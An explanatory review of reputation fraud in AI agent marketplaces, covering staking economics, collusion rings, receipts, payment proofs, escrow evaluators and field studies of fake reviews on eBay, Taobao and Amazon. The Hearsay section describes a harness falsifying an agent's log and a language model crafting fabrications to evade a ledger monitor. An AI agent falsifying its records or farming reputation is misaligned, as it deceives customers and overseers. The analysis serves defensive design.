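Friedman and Resnick's players have the same amount at risk in every round. In a market, however, a good record attracts more and larger jobs, so the amount an agent can steal grows with its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect. An agent has an average score F and a depth of record M, both between 0 and 1, which together determine v, the value of the business customers entrust to it each period. In each period the agent either works honestly or steals what it can and starts again from a poor reputation.

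The one-period comparison uses five more quantities:

- θ is the share of v that the agent can steal.
- f is the share of v that it earns in fees if it stays honest.
- κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating, including the cost of rebuilding a reputation.
- κS is the stake as a share of v.
- a is the return that each dollar of stake would have earned elsewhere during the period.

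Cheating brings (θ − κS)v − κR. Honest work brings fv − aκSv, minus the cost of the effort. If vmax is the business of an agent with a perfect score and a full record, then ignoring effort the two are equal for that agent when the stake is

κS = (θ − f − κR/vmax) / (1 − a).

Under the proportions in Gatta and colleagues' baseline, an agent that handles $1,000 of business at its peak can steal 70% of it, earns 6% in fees and needs $50 to start over. If the return forgone on locked money is a = 0.05, one of the values they try, the threshold is (0.70 − 0.06 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.621, or a stake of $621. A cheat would take $700, lose the $621 stake and spend $50 to start over, which leaves $29. An honest agent would earn $60 in fees and forgo $31 on the locked money, which also leaves $29.

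For an agent with only $100 of business, the same calculation gives a stake of about $15, because the $50 restart cost offsets most of what it could steal. An agent with less than about $78 of business needs no stake. The required stake therefore grows proportionally faster than the business.

Gatta and colleagues call this threshold myopic. If the stake is below it, cheating is more profitable than honesty in that one period for at least the agents with the best reputations. Cheating may still be more profitable at stakes above the threshold, because the calculation leaves out the effort of honest work. If that effort cost the agent $30, cheating would leave the agent $30 better off than honesty at a stake of $621. The threshold also ignores future earnings, which usually favor honesty.

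Suppose there is no stake and the agent values a dollar next period at β dollars today. A fee income of $60 per period is worth 60/(1 − β) dollars in total. That is $600 with β = 0.9, less than the $700 the agent could steal, and $1,200 with β = 0.95. When reputations change very slowly, the temptation to steal therefore grows with reputation at β = 0.9 and shrinks at β = 0.95. If β = 0.9 and a new identity attracts $10 of business, the agent does better to stay honest until it handles about $446 per period and to cheat above that, so its reputation protects customers only up to that level.

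Counting future earnings also lowers the stake needed. For β = 0.9, a = 0.03 and slowly changing reputations, Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically with stakes of 0, 10, 20 and 30% of the business. At 30%, cheating was unprofitable at every level of reputation, whereas the one-period formula gives a required stake of 61%.

The model covers exploiting a reputation but not faking one, which Gatta and colleagues mention as an extension. Faking still affects the model because it can lower the cost of rebuilding a reputation, which is part of κR. If fabricated entries let the agent restore its standing for $5 instead of $50, the one-period stake rises from $621 to $668. The change matters more in the example without a stake, where it makes cheating profitable at every level of business, even the $10 that a new identity attracts.

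The model also assumes that slashing is certain. If the marketplace took the stake only half the time, the same one-period calculation would require a stake of $1,311. Locking up that much would cost an honest agent about $66 per period, more than its $60 in fees, so the agent would leave the market. Gatta and colleagues limit their analysis to smaller stakes. They note that stakes large enough to eliminate the honest profit could be counterproductive, and they leave that case to future work.

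Even a moderate stake has side effects. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the stake never increases the effort of an agent that always stays honest, and may reduce it, because the cost of the locked money makes additional business less attractive. They advise setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires. A marketplace can also reduce the burden by paying interest on the stake or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

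### A stake for every identity

*AGNT2*, the design for a blockchain on which agents trade, uses stakes to deter fabrication. Every identity must lock up a minimum stake, so K fake customers tie up K times the minimum. The score also gives less credit for repeated partners, because it weights the number of interactions by the number of distinct counterparties. Once a ring has no new counterparties left, further fake jobs among its members increase the score at most log-linearly. If the score grew with the logarithm of the job count, for instance, going from 100 to 1,000 fake jobs would add no more than going from 10 to 100 did. Scores decay when an agent is inactive. The software also flags unusual trading patterns, such as an agent dealing equally often with all its partners, and freezes the agent's reputation until someone has reviewed it.

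The diversity rule is more useful than a plain count of jobs because fake jobs are almost free in this design. Two agents can open a private channel, exchange signed interactions, and settle up to 1,000 of them in one on-chain transaction, so a single fee covers them all. Weighting the count by distinct partners makes these fakes much less rewarding and forces the principal to create more identities.

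Suppose the minimum stake is $20 per identity and a principal wants an agent with twenty different customers. The principal needs 21 identities, which requires $420 in stakes. Each identity can serve as a customer for all the others, so the same $420 gives all 21 agents twenty customers each. The principal gets the money back when it closes the identities. At a 5% annual return, locking up $420 for a month costs less than two dollars in forgone returns.

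The stake therefore deters only if the principal risks losing it. *AGNT2* lets a challenger prove that a recorded step broke the protocol's rules, for example that a payment went out in the wrong order, but a staged job can follow every rule. The proofs do not cover the correctness of output from services based on language models, whose output varies from run to run, and the paper leaves disputes about quality to later work. In the basic condition, p is close to zero for a careful ring, and so is pS.

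The paper does not set the minimum stake or the weight of the diversity term, and it describes the result as economic and statistical deterrence. An attacker with enough money can still defeat it. The diversity rule also disadvantages some honest agents. For example, a translator with one large, satisfied client gets less credit than a member of a collusive ring with twenty fake clients.

### Who decides that an entry is fake?

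The main difficulty with stakes, as Friedman and Resnick noted in 2001, is that, unlike fees, they require some authority to decide whether their owner has misbehaved. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum proposed a way to make that decision. Agents would lock up more money for more valuable tasks. Negative feedback from a client would start an arbitration, decided by a majority of independent validators (a human jury, validators with stakes of their own, or a vote by the members of an online organization). If they found against the agent, the system would destroy part of the stake and pay the rest to the client.

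Arbitration could work for a cheated customer, but neither party to a fabricated entry will start it. Paying compensation from the stake can also weaken the deterrent. If half of a $19.50 stake goes to a client who belongs to the ring, the ring loses only $9.75. Only the part that the system destroys or pays to people outside the ring should count as S.

In the *ERC-8004* thread, Andrew of the team Axiom Agentics proposed letting any agent, not just the two parties, challenge an assessment by posting a dispute bond. Suppose an investigation costs $3 and the bond is $5. A successful challenger gets the bond back with a $10 reward, and an unsuccessful one loses it. A challenge is then worth bringing if the chance of winning exceeds 53%. A challenger needs evidence from outside the colluding pair to be that confident. Andrew also suggested that the parties agree beforehand on a machine-readable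 promise, so that validators could check a log of the work against it. This would make many honest disputes easier to settle, but two accomplices can write a promise and a log that match.

Stakes work best when the misconduct itself produces the proof. In *AGNT2*, if both parties to a private channel sign two conflicting versions of its balance with the same sequence number, the signatures prove the misconduct without any need for interpretation, and the protocol slashes both parties. There is no comparable proof that a recorded job never happened.

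Agents can also reuse a stake. The $19.50 deposit that was enough to deter one fake is too small if it covers fifty. The fifty fakes bring a net $97.50, so even if the marketplace almost certainly catches at least one, the faker loses the deposit only once and keeps about $78. A faker can also withdraw the deposit after a few weeks and use it for a new identity. The marketplace can respond by requiring a separate stake for each entry and holding it until the challenge period ends.

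But this makes the system expensive for honest agents. An agent that does 200 one-dollar jobs in a month would need $3,900 in stakes if the holding periods overlapped. At a 5% annual return, locking up that money costs the agent only about $16 a month. Raising the $3,900 is the larger obstacle, and wrong verdicts may cost more than either. If arbitrators mistakenly slashed the stakes on 1% of honest entries, the agent would lose almost 20 cents on average for every dollar it earned.

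The forum proposal would reduce the burden by letting agents with good records post smaller stakes. An agent could convert its record into tokens, then use them in place of part of its stake or lend them to a newcomer as an endorsement. If the newcomer misbehaved, the endorser would lose some of its tokens too. This would help honest newcomers who have a willing sponsor, but it would also give farmers another reason to fabricate records, which would save them money on stakes as well as attract customers. If the endorser's tokens came from fabricated entries, the ring would lose only what it had spent on making those entries.

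The jurors may belong to the ring as well. If the ring controls 30% of the jury pool and each case goes to five jurors drawn at random, it gets a majority in about 16% of cases. With 25 jurors it gets one in less than 2%, so larger juries help as long as the ring is a minority. If it controls 60% of the pool, going from five jurors to 25 raises its share of majorities from 68% to 85%. Where anyone can register jurors for free, a ring can reach 60% cheaply. It can then acquit its own members and convict honest competitors to take their stakes.

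A marketplace could avoid this by judging the cases itself. But *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models for-profit platforms that choose whether to disclose ratings faithfully and whether to remove fake reviews, and points out that they may distort the record in their own interest. A platform that takes a commission on every sale also earns one on staged sales. Customers would need a way to check the marketplace's verdicts, such as published evidence and an appeal to someone the marketplace does not pay.

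## Security analyses of receipts, payment proofs and validators

A jury or marketplace needs evidence to judge a disputed entry. Designers of agent markets have proposed several kinds that an agent can attach to an entry, from a second signature to a certificate produced inside a processor. The stronger kinds give better proof that some work took place, but almost no evidence that the customer and the agent are independent of each other. A collusion ring can therefore produce most of them by doing a little real work for itself.

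### One log, two histories

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that a log alone cannot settle some claims about what an agent did. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. In one world, the agent sent emails a and b, both approved. In another, it also sent c, which nobody approved, and left c out of its log. The log is the same in both worlds, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs has to answer "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains do not change this, because they remain valid if c was never logged. Records from a mail gateway run by someone else would distinguish the two worlds, because they would include c.

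The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never records one it did not take, and that independent writers are accurate. A reputation farmer violates the first assumption by recording fabricated actions. If the second writer is an accomplice, the assumption about independent writers fails too.

The core of the argument still holds when log entries can be fabricated, because fabrication adds possible worlds and so cannot make an ambiguous record unambiguous. Suppose A translated the contract in one world and only signed a receipt with B in the other. Both worlds contain the same receipt, so no rule based only on the receipt can distinguish them. Zhao's positive result, that one recorded action without a matching approval refutes the firm's claim, becomes weaker because its proof assumes that recorded actions are real. If entries may be fabricated, the action must also appear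 in an honest outsider's records to refute the claim.

The remedy applies only in part. An outside recorder that every job had to pass through would expose an invented translation, because it would have no record of the work. But if A really translates the contract, B really pays, and one principal owns both, an accurate recorder would log exactly what it would log for two strangers. Even a complete record of events cannot distinguish the two cases without information about who controls the keys.

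The proof concerns certainty, but evidence can still change how likely an entry is to be genuine. If a document costs a ring $5 to stage and an honest pair nothing extra, fewer rings will produce it. In the economic models, such a document raises c, the unrecoverable cost of a fabricated entry.

### Records that are false from the start

An agent's harness is the software that calls the model, runs its tools and usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), by contrast, a hash chain with a secret key detected all 500 changes made after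 the entries were written.

Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded the harness's traffic with the model and the processes and files on the machine, two points the harness cannot avoid. They compared the ledger with the log, counting items missing from the log as omissions and items found only in the log as fabrications. This exposed all 28 falsehoods.

Those cases were easy because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, they fixed every rule before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to insert fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts using newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record passed. A one-line fix, which lets each ledger item support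 only one log item, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

This setup protects an honest operator against a dishonest harness. An operator who is farming reputation could rewrite the ledger as well, so the remaining safeguard is a copy held by someone else. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the harder test, which matched the ledger byte for byte. Such copies would expose an agent that never called the provider's model it claims to have used for a translation, but not a ring that pays for the call and translates a contract nobody needed.

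### Signatures from the customer and from services

A signature by both parties proves that two keys signed the same text, which is useful if at least one of the keyholders is honest. An early version of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's site went slightly further by letting a client rate an agent only after the agent's owner or operator had signed an authorization. This keeps strangers from posting unsolicited ratings, but a colluding ring can authorize its own members, and the text states that Sybil attacks remain possible. An agent can also avoid bad ratings by declining to authorize clients who seem likely to complain.

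A receipt from a service that the agent called adds evidence from a third party. In Figuera's protocol, the service encrypts its receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log. The owner can then check an agent that runs on somebody else's computers. To counter a service that colludes with the operator, Figuera relies on plurality. If an action would normally involve several services, only a genuine one leaves receipts from all of them, so a lone receipt is suspicious. Figuera does not formalize this argument and calls it defense in depth, not a guarantee.

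Whether receipts from several services help depends on who picks the services. If a customer picked three at random and each had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, all three would be corrupt in one case out of a thousand. A farmer who picks the services can run all three, and then the receipts always agree. Several receipts therefore help only if the customer decides beforehand which services count and the ring controls none of them. The ring can then no longer invent a job outright, but it can still stage one by calling those services and paying their prices.

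A dishonest service can also sign an old event again. The owner's software merges receipts with the same service, action, data and time (to the second), but the service writes the time and can change it to avoid the merge.

Receipts are also difficult to use for judging reputation because only the owner can decrypt them, and a prospective customer sees only the ones the owner chooses to disclose. Signing a receipt takes only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing, including when an accomplice signs it. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, because services gain nothing from issuing receipts, and suggests that payment systems could require receipts before settling payments.

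### Proof of payment

A payment on a public ledger is harder to fabricate because the network confirms it independently of the two parties. Under x402, an agent requests a service, the server answers with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorization. A rating in ERC-8004 can cite the resulting transaction, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* notes that the standard neither requires nor verifies the citation. At most 1.3% of the entries in that study contain a payment proof or a link to a task.

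In *SoK*, a survey of infrastructure for agent markets, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how the standard's reference software handles incorrect citations. One of the eight records they submitted had consistent links to work and payment, and the other seven had missing or inconsistent links. The registry accepted all eight, but a separate check in the application accepted only the consistent one. Such a check should also let each payment support only one rating, for the same reason that Dai and colleagues had to stop fabrications from reusing genuine sentences.

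A correct citation proves that money moved between two addresses, but not that the service was delivered. *A402* (2026) notes that x402 confirms the payment before the server delivers the result, so a dishonest or broken provider can keep the money and send nothing. The paper's alternative uses an adaptor signature. To complete the signature and collect the payment, the provider must release a secret that comes from executing the service. The design also needs secure hardware.

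A payment does not prove that the payer and the payee are different people. The main cost of paying oneself is the network fee, which Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, put at $0.017 on average for x402 payments. The median payment in their data is $0.01, so the fee on a typical purchase is larger than the price. On a staged $100 sale, the same fee is only 0.017% of the price. Payment proofs are therefore weakest for large transactions, which would impress a customer most.

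The developer of the AgentBond system argued in the *ERC-8004* thread that a reputation built from escrow payments and forfeited bonds cannot be faked, because every data point is an on-chain transaction. But a principal could use real transactions to show $3,000 in completed work by sending the same $100 through escrow thirty times. With four transactions per job and no commission, this would cost about $2.

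Payments are stronger evidence when they go to someone outside the ring, because the outsider keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues use this idea in a maximum-flow score that starts from the providers a customer already pays. They prove that a ring cannot raise its score above the amount it has spent with outside providers if it controls none of the customer's existing providers and has no honest customers.

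### Escrow with an evaluator

An escrow holds the client's money until someone confirms delivery. In *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, the client deposits the price, the provider submits the work, and only an evaluator can mark the job as completed, which releases the money. A completed job proves that the evaluator's key approved it. The evaluator has to be honest and competent.

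Sun and colleagues tested the escrow software on jobs that required computing a document's hash, an answer that can be checked. They deliberately included evaluator failures in their scenarios, so the results show which outcomes the escrow permits, not how often they occur. With an ordinary evaluator, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. When software checked the hash and the provider could start the check itself, the escrow paid for none of the wrong submissions and all 16 correct ones.

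Few jobs have such a check. Sun and colleagues prove a version of the two-worlds argument for jobs without one. They show that if the same record of an approved job can accompany either good or bad work, no one can tell from the record alone whether the approval was wrong. A proof tied to the exact output and tested against an agreed condition removes this ambiguity, but only for that condition.

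The evaluator may also be an accomplice. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum described a provider that acts as its own evaluator under a second address. The job completes normally, the client gets nothing for its money, and no event in the log indicates harm. A reputation farmer also controls the client, so it gets the deposit back, minus fees. A reply in the thread explains that the contract cannot prevent this because it can check only that the addresses differ, not whether different actors control them.

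The reply suggests drawing evaluators pseudo-randomly from a pool of participants who have posted stakes. Random selection makes it much harder for a provider to approve its own bad work, unless the ring dominates the pool. It does little against staging, because an honest evaluator who receives a competent translation will approve it and has no reason to ask whether the client wanted it.

Many evaluators will be language models, which make mistakes. Sun and colleagues had models judge 120 answers, of which human raters had found 72 inadequate. Three sizes of Qwen3.5, from smallest to largest, approved 57, 28 and 19 of the inadequate answers. The larger models also withheld approval from more of the 48 adequate answers (4, 17 and 19, in the same order).

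Committees help less than their size suggests if the members share a model or a source. For n evaluators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If evaluators' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, 25 evaluators average out their errors only as well as three independent ones. Evaluators can also be bribed. Sun and colleagues show that bonds deter bribery if each exceeds g / (tq), where g is the briber's gain, t is the number of approvals needed and q is the chance that an evaluator who votes falsely loses its bond. For subjective work, q may be close to zero, and then no affordable bond is large enough.

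Evaluation is also expensive for small jobs. Ramji and colleagues cite minimum fees such as $1.00, a hundred times the median x402 payment. To keep evaluation costs to 5% of the job price, a marketplace would have to evaluate only jobs of $20 or more, or sample one penny job in 2,000. At that sampling rate, deterring the fake entry in the earlier example, which had a net gain of $1.95, would require a stake of $3,900, even if the evaluator caught every fake it checked.

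### Running the job again

If a computation gives the same output every time, others can check the result by repeating it. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread described AgentChain, in which a worker locks up collateral and publishes a result that anyone can challenge for 24 hours, or up to 48 when the network is congested. If someone does, the two sides compare intermediate states, narrowing the disagreement to one-eighth of the remaining steps each round. After 11 rounds, they have narrowed four billion steps to one, which the contract can check. The loser forfeits its collateral.

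Repeating a computation proves that a particular program turns a particular input into a particular output, and it needs only one honest watcher who has the input and repeats the work. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated rules, can establish the same without a watcher, but generating one may take too long or cost too much for the job. Sun and colleagues point out that neither method proves that the output meets the customer's needs unless the rules include those needs. Repetition also fails for most language-model services.

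ERC-8004 has a registry for validators' checks, but in the early version the agent's owner or operator names the validator, and the standard doesn't cover penalties for validators. A colluding ring can therefore appoint its own validator. Customers can prevent this by accepting only well-known validators, but the ring can respond by doing the computation correctly. For example, two accomplices who sort lists for each other will win every challenge. For each entry, they only have to do the computation and pay the validator's fee. Having three validators repeat each job quadruples the computing, for honest agents as well as for the ring.

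### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor. The hardware hashes the program loaded there and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. The program can tie this statement to its output. A reader has to trust the manufacturer, whose key anchors the signature, and the hardware's resistance to attack. Attestation covers even jobs that nobody can repeat exactly, including those done by a language model. It could also prevent the kind of falsification that Dai and colleagues introduced. If the harness runs inside the protected area and its published code records events accurately, the operator cannot replace it undetected with a version that falsifies the log.

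The guarantee covers only what happens inside the protected area. Sun and colleagues note that current evidence of capability often omits parts of the agent, including its tools and memory, and they require the receipt to tie the delivered result to the attested program. Even if the evidence covers those parts and the receipt makes that link, the program still answers any request it receives. The hardware will therefore produce an accurate attestation for a translation whether the customer is a Sybil or a stranger.

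### Who stands behind the key

Evidence about the work doesn't show whether the parties are independent, so some designers attach evidence about the principal. ERC-8226, a draft standard presented in the ERC-8004 thread, lets a verified principal give an agent limited authority and lets contracts look up the principal behind the agent. It is meant to control trade in regulated assets, but a rating system could use the same lookup to ignore praise between agents with the same principal and to carry a bad record over to that principal's next agent. Both uses depend on verifying the principal. Another proposal in the thread would put an authorizer's signature on every agent transaction, but anyone can create a signing key for free, so the signature doesn't establish who the authorizer is unless someone has checked.

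The credential issuer must be honest and careful. Even then, as Ramji and colleagues note, a credential certifies an identity, not the quality of a service. The five translation firms that pooled their trust in the earlier example would all pass an identity check, because they really are five separate firms.

A ring can also rent credentials from people who have no interest in the market. If they charge $20 each, credentials for twenty customers cost the ring $400, which it does not get back. Locking up $420 in stakes for a month cost less than $2 in forgone returns, so verification would be the better deterrent at $20 per credential. At fifty cents per credential, the ring would pay $10, and it could spread that cost over many ratings if each credential stayed valid.

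Protecting privacy makes it harder to check whether two agents have the same owner. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) observes that ERC-8004 creates a permanent public graph of who dealt with whom, and proposes credentials that let an agent prove a claim, such as personhood, without exposing its dealings. But proof that a verified person is behind each of two agents does not show whether it is the same person. To show that, the credential would also have to give each person one fixed pseudonym in each market, as in Friedman and Resnick's scheme.

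Payment keys are a poor substitute for such a pseudonym. One participant in the ERC-8004 thread reported that when a regulated custodian holds an agent's signing key, the payment proof carries the custodian's signature instead of the agent's. A system that treated a shared key as a sign of common ownership could mistake the custodian's unrelated clients for a ring. It would also treat a real ring that used several custodians as separate customers.

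## Field studies of fake reviews and staged sales

Online marketplaces for people have long kept payment records, and many also use escrow and delivery tracking. Studies of eBay, Taobao and Amazon describe how sellers get false praise despite these safeguards, usually by paying for a real transaction and arranging the rating in advance.

### Penny sales on eBay

eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other after every sale. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for listings that seemed to exist only to produce those ratings. A university press release, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), reports that 526 sellers posted 6,526 such listings between June and December 2005, and 5,127 of them ended in a sale. More than 80% of the listings had a fixed price of one cent. eBay charged 25 cents for the listing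 and 5 cents for the fixed-price option, so the seller lost 29 cents on each one-cent sale and gained a rating.

Buyers farmed ratings this way too. Brown and Morgan bought a one-cent e-book that advised readers to reach a feedback score of 100 within days by buying 100 nearly free items, which would cost a dollar at a cent each.

One seller posted 304 such offers in June 2005, at a net loss of $87.64. Once his score reached 598, he listed parcels of undeveloped land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. None of the land deals brought him positive feedback, which is suspicious but does not prove he cheated the buyers.

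eBay's fee was too low to satisfy the deterrence condition from the economic models, because a one-cent sale raised the score as much as a land sale. If the score had measured the value of past sales, the 304 offers would have added only a few dollars to it.

### Staged orders on Taobao

Weighting by value doesn't help if the seller stages sales at full price and gets the money back. This is called brushing, and Chinese sellers do it on a large scale. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, infiltrated five websites that organized it for sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace for small shops. Over two months in early 2014, they recorded 219,165 tasks from more than 11,000 sellers. The goods were worth $3.45 million, or about $16 per order.

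The seller first deposits the price of the goods and a commission with the website. A worker accepts the task, usually within minutes, and follows a script meant to look like ordinary shopping. For example, the worker may have to search Taobao for given keywords, browse three other shops, stay on the product page for five minutes and hold a sham chat with the seller. The worker then orders the product and pays real money into Alipay, Taobao's escrow service.

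For physical goods, the seller enters a tracking number bought from the website for 40 to 70 cents. Most sellers ship nothing, though a few send an empty parcel. The worker waits as long as a normal delivery would take, typically two to four days, then confirms receipt and leaves top marks. Alipay pays the seller, and the website reimburses the worker from the deposit and adds 80% of the commission.

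The average commission was 28 to 38 cents, depending on the website. A staged order for physical goods therefore cost the seller roughly $0.70 to $1.10, including the tracking number.

An order of this kind has a real payment, a tracking number, a confirmation of receipt and a review from an account with a purchase history. The websites sold aged accounts to workers for 20 to 50 cents each. Some sellers collected workers' phone numbers or chat messages to use as evidence in an appeal if Taobao accused them of fraud. Xu and colleagues conclude that the only difference from a real purchase is whether the goods arrive. They suggest that Taobao check tracking numbers with the delivery companies. This would work only with honest companies, since some were supplying the websites with unused tracking labels.

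The websites also had to keep their own users from cheating each other. Like honest marketplaces, they held the sellers' money in escrow, scored workers on experience, and let sellers demand a deposit from workers who might otherwise take the commission and then complain to Taobao for a refund.

Taobao penalized only 89 of the 4,109 shops that the researchers identified, or 2.2%. The true rate could be higher, because some penalties may have come after the study ended. It could also be lower, because the researchers could identify a shop only by accepting one of its tasks. They missed many sellers with strict requirements for workers' accounts or locations, who were probably harder for Taobao to catch.

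The researchers also compared these shops with 4,000 randomly chosen shops of similar age and trade. Among clothing shops, the median brushing shop gained 22 to 30 reputation points in four weeks, while the median comparison shop gained none. Xu and colleagues describe the growth as up to ten times faster. But each staged order adds a point by definition, and about half the comparison shops seem to have made no sales that month, so the comparison does not show that the brushing shops then gained real customers.

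A newer service, sold through a website, offered to take over a seller's account and add 251 points for $96, or 10,001 points for $2,080. Xu and colleagues traced 12 shops that used it. Each gained its points within a day, but its score then stayed flat for 10 to 15 days, so the higher score apparently brought few immediate sales. Taobao reset two of the 12 scores to zero.

### The market for Amazon reviews

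Amazon labels a review a "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how sellers buy reviews that carry this label. A seller posts a photo of a product in a private Facebook group and asks for reviewers. To hide the connection from Amazon, the seller gives them search keywords instead of a link. A reviewer buys the product, posts a detailed five-star review, preferably after ten days and with photos, and gets a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also offered a cash payment, which averaged $6.24.

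From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from these groups as randomly as they could and used the keywords to find the products on Amazon. They also recorded the dates of each seller's first and last posts. The researchers tracked the ratings, prices and sales ranks of about 1,500 products found this way, along with those of competitors. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 active groups, each with an average of about 16,000 members and 568 new requests, though many people belonged to several groups.

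The sample includes only products whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all products have fake reviews. It also misses sellers who recruit through more private channels. Well-known brands, for instance, were almost absent, but they may recruit elsewhere.

Most of the products already had reviews when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them. The median product was about five months old and had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars.

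He and colleagues calculated how many additional real sales would pay for one fake review. Let m be the seller's margin before fees as a share of the price, k Amazon's commission and f the share that goes to sales tax and PayPal. With no cash payment to the reviewer, the break-even number of sales is

(1 − m + f + k) / (m − k).

The number of additional sales needed to cover one fake review is the cost of the review divided by the profit on one real sale, both as shares of the price. With an 8% commission and 9.5% for tax and PayPal, a $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 additional sales. If it costs $20 to make, it needs 8.1. Fake reviews are therefore more profitable for products that are cheap to make, which are often the worse ones. For an automated service with almost no production cost, such as machine translation, the figure is about 0.2 sales, so one new customer would cover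 the cost of five fake reviews.

When the campaigns began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales increased from about 16 units a week to about 20, and the products appeared higher in search results. But the ratings began to fall after two weeks. When recruiting stopped, sales fell, and the products' average ratings ended up lower than before the campaigns. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%.

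One-star reviews increased most among new products. A good product that only needed early customers should have kept its high ratings, so He and colleagues reject the idea that sellers mainly use fake reviews to help good products get started. Some customers may have left one star just to correct an inflated average, but they too had presumably expected a better product.

Sales rose during campaigns, but the reviews were not the only possible cause. Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the time, and many campaigns followed a slump from which sales might have recovered anyway. Better evidence came when Amazon briefly deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just beforehand missed the usual boost but otherwise behaved like the rest. By comparing them with products that kept their fake reviews, He and colleagues found that the reviews had a large causal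 effect on sales. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have had similar sales.

Amazon usually acted much more slowly. It eventually deleted a little under half the reviews of the recruiting products, compared with about a quarter for competitors. But it took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, while the average campaign lasted 23 days.

### False information and general mistrust

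Fake reviews can also affect products that have none. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, distinguish two effects. Misinformation leads shoppers to overrate products with fake reviews, while mistrust leads them to discount all ratings, including honest ones, because they know some are fake.

A fuller draft, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), expresses this in a simple equation. Let R be a product's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, p the chance, in a shopper's estimate, that the seller bought reviews, and b the quality the shopper would expect in that case. If honest ratings equal quality, the shopper expects a quality of

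pb + (1 − p)R.

Suppose a product has a rating of 0.8, but a shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller bought reviews and the quality is only 0.5. The shopper expects a quality of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, which undervalues an honest product worth 0.8 and overvalues a manipulated one worth 0.5.

Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people ten Amazon product pages each and asked how likely it was that the seller had bought reviews. The average answer was 42% for products whose sellers had bought reviews and 39% for the others. In a smaller follow-up, participants could also read the reviews, but this did not help them tell the two groups apart; the averages were 35.2% and 34.8%.

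The payment rule makes the exact percentages less reliable. A participant who answered x% earned x cents if the seller had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if not. Someone who believed the chance was 40% would expect 52 cents from answering honestly but 60 cents from answering zero. Evidently not everyone exploited this, and participants' failure to tell the two groups apart is still informative. But the simulations use the percentages as a measure of mistrust, so errors in the percentages also affect the simulation results. When asked directly how many products in 100 had fake reviews, participants gave an average of 31.

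The researchers then estimated how Amazon shoppers respond to price and expected quality, using weekly data on 3,832 products. After removing suspected fake reviews, they estimated that a genuine customer had a 41% chance of a five-star experience with a manipulated product and a 64% chance with an honest one. Fake reviews had raised the manipulated products' ratings by an average of 0.7 stars. They used these estimates to simulate the market with and without fake reviews, and with and without mistrust, letting sellers adjust their prices. The table gives the draft's results as changes from a market with neither fake reviews nor mistrust.

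| Simulated market | Consumer welfare | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.79% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, mistrustful shoppers | +0.15% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews, mistrustful shoppers | −0.68% | −1.0% |

Misinformation causes nearly all the harm to consumers. Mistrust also leads shoppers to make mistakes, but mostly between products of similar value. It also forces sellers to compete more on price, because a high rating no longer justifies as large a premium. In the draft, this makes shoppers slightly better off when mistrust is the only problem. The 2025 version concludes more cautiously that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

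Honest sellers bear much of the cost. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarizes the 2025 version, fake reviews raise manipulators' unit sales by an average of 27.2% and reduce those of honest sellers by 4.4%. The draft's simulations keep the range of products fixed, but over time lower profits could drive good sellers out of the market, and shoppers might then lose what they had gained from lower prices.

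Nobody has observed Amazon without fake reviews, so these results depend on the model of demand. An experiment that randomly assigns who sees fake reviews can test the misinformation effect more directly. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, 10,000 people in the United Kingdom chose among five equally priced products, one better than the rest and one worse, on a site resembling Amazon. Gandhi and colleagues cite the experiment's estimate that fake reviews cost consumers 12 cents per dollar spent. Teaching participants about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%. The 12-cent estimate is not directly comparable with the percentages in the table, which are shares of total consumer welfare, and because prices were equal, the experiment could not capture any gain from price competition.

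### What a platform gains from false ratings

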